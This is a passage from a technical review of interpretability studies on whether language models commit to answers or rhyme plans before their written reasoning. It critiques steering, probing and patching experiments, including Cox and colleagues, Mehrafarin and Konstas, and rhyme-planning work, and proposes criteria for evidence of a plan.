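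So the direction influences the answer, but the pushes were very large. Since w is the mean hidden state before "yes" answers minus the mean before "no" answers, α = 1 would move the average "no" state at the colon onto the average "yes" state. The weakest push was twice that size and was applied at every token. As the pushes got stronger, the models wrote more responses with no extractable answer, which ended most of the sweeps early.

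The steering also started after the colon, so it never changed the hidden state that the probe reads. The experiment shows that the direction matters while the model is writing, but it does not show that the direction's value before the reasoning determines the answer. A more direct test would change only the state at the colon, by about one w, and then let the model reason without steering.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

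Cox and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote when steering made them answer wrongly. They used GPT-5-mini, another language model, to judge whether each chain of thought contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

In some cases the model invented a premise. When steered towards "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then said it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

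To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it classify 200 responses a second time, and 81.5% got the same label. The first round gives an idea of how common each pattern was:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

Cox and colleagues use these patterns to answer two rival explanations of the flips. One is that steering breaks the model's ability to reason. They reply that random directions of the same length should then work equally well, and that inventing a premise to support the wrong answer requires intact reasoning. The reply is convincing for some responses. Under the weakest steering, Qwen 2.5 1.5B defended "telling on people" as another name for whistleblowing, which is wrong but coherent. But 108 of the 200 responses had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't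 follow, as we would expect from a damaged model. Such responses became more common as the steering got stronger.

The other explanation is that steering changes the content of the reasoning, which then determines the answer in the normal way. Cox and colleagues reply that the conclusion sometimes changes while the reasoning stays correct, as with the limes. But they acknowledge that they also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer, so steering may have selected "yes" or "no" at that point without affecting any earlier belief. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to stop steering before the final-answer phrase, which Cox and colleagues leave to future work.

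The two replies also rely on different responses from the model. We would expect invented premises if steering changes the reasoning, which then determines the answer, and conclusions that don't follow if steering acts on the answer tokens. Steering that does both will produce both patterns, even if the model had no answer before it started to reason.

Cox and colleagues argue from the invented premises that the direction represents more than a preference for one answer token. They suggest that it represents a general concept, such as "implausible", from which the answer can be inferred. When they applied the output layer to the directions, the top tokens for Anachronisms included "impossible", but most of the top tokens for Gemma 2 2B had no obvious connection with the tasks ("amsmath" and "Hotspur", for example). They take no position on whether steering changes an answer the model has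 already committed to. A concept like "implausible" would be at least as consistent with the model leaning towards an answer as with its having committed to one.

### When the reasoning is false

Cox and colleagues tested commitment more directly by having GPT-5 make small edits to a model's correct reasoning, such as adding a "not", so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The model then had to finish the response. The table shows how many answers changed, out of 50 for each model and task:

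| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social Chemistry | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 62% | 18% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 36% | 14% | 42% |

Every model changed its answers most often on Anachronisms, even though the early probe was almost perfect there and the models rarely needed their reasoning to answer. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly".

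The Social Chemistry results look more like commitment to an early answer, because the probe was just as good there but false reasoning changed far fewer answers. But resisting false reasoning doesn't by itself show that a model chose its answer early. Most answers also stayed the same on Logical Deduction, where the probes were weakest. The facts about the books are still in the prompt, so a model can ignore a false step by going back to them.

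The reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B is the clearest example of a model with information that a probe can read but that has no apparent effect on its answers. Its early probe did well on Anachronisms, but steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly any more answers than steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models' answers depend more on their written reasoning.

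It's also possible that the probe on this task detects something in the question that the model doesn't need. In one of the sentences, a man talks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a classifier could learn that the answer is usually "yes" when a sentence about a historical event mentions an iPhone. Or the model may use the information but have corrected for the steering during its reasoning. Cox and colleagues concede that their steering method may not be suited to reasoning models.

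### A separate direction for every question

Mehrafarin and Konstas report a much larger effect from changing a single hidden state. When they changed the last state of a prompt that tells the model to give only the answer, the model's accuracy rose above its accuracy with full reasoning.

They built on their experiment of inserting hidden states from a model's reasoning into the direct prompt. For each question, they averaged the "recovering" states, which had led to the correct answer (c⁺), and the "failed" states, which had not (c⁻). They then subtracted half of the second average from the first to get a direction for that question:

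d = c⁺ − ½c⁻.

Finally, they rotated the last state of the direct prompt until it pointed along d, without changing its length, and let the model generate text as usual. These are the average results on 25 tasks:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Full reasoning | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Rotated towards c⁺ | 80% | 17 | 82% | 18 |
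| Rotated towards d | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated towards c⁻ | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated towards the task's average d | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the representation space of the direct prompt "holds a direction" that leads to the correct answer. But every vector space contains every direction, including one for each wrong answer, so it matters how the researchers found this one. They used the model's written reasoning and the correct answer to the question.

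Suppose the model has no information about the answer to a yes-or-no question. When inserted, half of the states from its reasoning make it answer "yes" and half make it answer "no". The researchers keep the states that give the correct answer and average them. Rotating towards this average will probably make the model answer correctly, but only because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the states.

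Some of the results look very much like this. On the six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of Qwen's states were recovering, close to the 50% in the example. On one of them, Causal Judgement, a probe could hardly distinguish recovering states from failed ones (its AUC was 0.52), but the question-specific directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. That makes sense if the recovering states push towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. They would have no common feature for a probe to learn, but the average for each question would still contain the right answer.

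The selection can't explain all of the improvement, because a model is unlikely to get an arithmetic problem right by chance. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. In one question, Ali had $21 and Leila gave him half of her $100. The model answered 121 with the unmodified direct prompt, but with the rotated state it wrote "add $21 and $50" and then the correct sum, 71.

But in that case the model was no longer answering directly. It wrote 39 tokens per question on GSM8K and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from written reasoning, though much shorter than usual. The overall average is lower, at 19 tokens, partly because Llama needed only 3 per question on Boolean Expressions.

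The paper's controls rule out some simpler explanations. Scaling the inserted direction to between half and four times its length hardly changed accuracy, so the direction matters more than the length. The failed states came from the same reasoning and the same layer, so inserting just any state from the right chain of thought isn't enough to improve accuracy. But c⁻ is not a neutral control, because the researchers selected its states for leading to wrong answers. On Boolean Expressions, Qwen's accuracy was 13% after rotating towards c⁻, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

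The task-wide average is more informative. It didn't raise mean accuracy, even on the questions whose directions went into it, and for both models it added more than ten points only on GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, the two tasks with multi-step arithmetic. An instruction to start calculating would help on all questions of that kind, so it would remain after averaging. Answers like "yes" or "B" would mostly cancel out because they differ from question to question. So the directions probably carry both an instruction to calculate and the answer itself, with the answer accounting for most of the effect on the other tasks.

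A further test with wrong answers would help to settle this. The researchers could pick a wrong option for each multiple-choice question, average the states that produce that option, and rotate towards the average. If the model then gives the chosen option about 85% of the time, the directions carry whichever answer the researchers select. If it gives that option much less often, correct answers have some advantage that selection doesn't explain. Mehrafarin and Konstas don't report such a test, or one that uses the direction from a single other question.

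They trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy did not change. This was only a first attempt, but it does not support the idea that the model had the solution before it wrote any reasoning. Their results show that inserting one state can be enough for a correct answer, but they do not show that such a state existed in advance.

### Planning a rhyme

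Rhyming poetry offers a better candidate for a plan. To make a rhyme sound natural, a writer has to choose the earlier words in the line with the rhyme in mind. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

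*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the same kind of auxiliary network as Hanna and Ameisen. It reports features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", could produce a line that ended with that word. This worked 70% of the time in a test on 25 poems.

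Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems and giving no figure for the strength of their interventions. The model and the auxiliary network are also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with a simpler method. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they averaged the hidden state over 85 first lines ending in that sound. They then took the difference between the averages for two groups, such as "-ick" and "-ain", multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at a single token before the second line. This intervention is much gentler than that of Cox and colleagues, yet it usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the original one.

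The researchers tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the words up to "every" prepare for "trick", the model should supply a word with that sound more often than chance, even without seeing "brick". All the models did so. When steering had changed the rhyme, for example from "every trick" to "sun and rain", the earlier words prepared for the new rhyme about as well as the unsteered words did for the original.

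Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of preparation in Qwen3 models. Steering with rhyme features changed the rhyme in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. But a model steered towards a new rhyme was just as likely to produce it after words written for the old rhyme as after words written for the new one. The difference in results may come from the tests. In a test without the first line, the words in between are the only clue to the rhyme, so even slight preparation will show. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering may have been strong enough to hide it.

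In most of the 23 models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Steering "brick" towards "-ain" is a bit like replacing it with "rain" in the prompt, and even a model that picks its rhymes at the last moment would change its rhyme. Steering also changed the words between the two rhymes, which is still evidence that the model uses the rhyme before it reaches the end of the second line. But the model could get the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time it needs it, without storing a plan anywhere else.

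Ma and Rui therefore compared the last word with the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, particularly in the larger models, although the rhyming word was on average eight tokens away. The researchers then patched in hidden states from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the model used that rhyme. These are the results when they patched all layers at once:

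| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. A probe could also read the rhyme there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing the state had almost no effect on the poem. A probe study alone would have found a plan at the line break in all three models.

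In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Changing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui add that patching might insert information at a point where the model doesn't normally read it.

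An experiment in *What's the plan?* resembles erasure and gives some idea of how much Gemma-3-27B depends on the line break. The researchers prevented later tokens from drawing on the last word, the line break or both. The model could still rhyme well unless both were blocked, although it prepared for the rhyme best over the words in between when neither was. This suggests that the line break contributes to the preparation, but the model doesn't need it to rhyme well.

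Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word there, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. He calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because his models were far smaller than Claude and he had to find the features differently.

It is unclear how far these results apply to reasoning. The first line of a poem already determines the rhyme sound, so the model doesn't have to compute it, and it needs to plan only a few words ahead. Poetry may also be an unusually easy place to find plans. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports looking for similar groups of features for code and cooking and finding none, but notes that models may plan in those areas in ways this method can't detect.

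### What evidence for a plan would look like

The rhyme studies suggest four conditions that evidence of a plan before a chain of thought would have to meet. Logical Deduction shows how researchers could test them.

1. *The information is readable before the reasoning.* A probe at the colon should predict the answer the model will reach, including on questions where its direct answer is different, and should beat a classifier that sees only the text.
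2. *It is sufficient when inserted.* The researchers replace the state at the colon with one from a question that leads to the opposite answer, then let the model reason without further interference. The final answer should change. Since the new state also contains information about the other question, they have to check that the model is still reasoning about the original books. A state from a question with the same answer should leave the answer as it was.
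3. *It is necessary when removed.* Erasing the answer's direction at the colon should change what follows more than erasing a random direction does. The final answer alone may not show this, because a model that loses an early answer can work it out again in writing. Questions that the model normally gets wrong are more useful here. If an early wrong answer is what leads the reasoning astray, erasing it should make the model right more often.
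4. *It shapes the steps in between.* After the state at the colon has changed, the reasoning should lead towards the new answer before it states it. To check this, the researchers can give the reasoning without its conclusion to an unmodified copy of the model and see which answer it gives.

None of the evidence so far meets all four conditions:

| Evidence | Readable in advance | Sufficient when inserted | Necessary when removed | Shapes the steps |
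|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Yes | Only when steered throughout the response | No test | Sometimes, under strong steering |
| Cox and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B on Anachronisms | Yes | Almost no effect | No test | No test |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | No sign of it | Yes, with states from the reasoning | No test | Yes, on arithmetic |
| Rhyme at the line break, Qwen3-32B | Yes | No | No test | Only when steered at the last word |
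| Rhyme at the line break, Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in about two thirds of cases | Not on its own | Yes |

The same tests could reveal a route if they targeted the method instead of the answer. On Parity, researchers could collect runs in which the model counts the 7s one by one and runs in which it crosses them out in pairs, then train a probe to predict the method from the model's state at the colon. If the model uses what this probe reads, inserting the state from a run that used pairs should make it cross out 7s in a string where it would otherwise have counted them.
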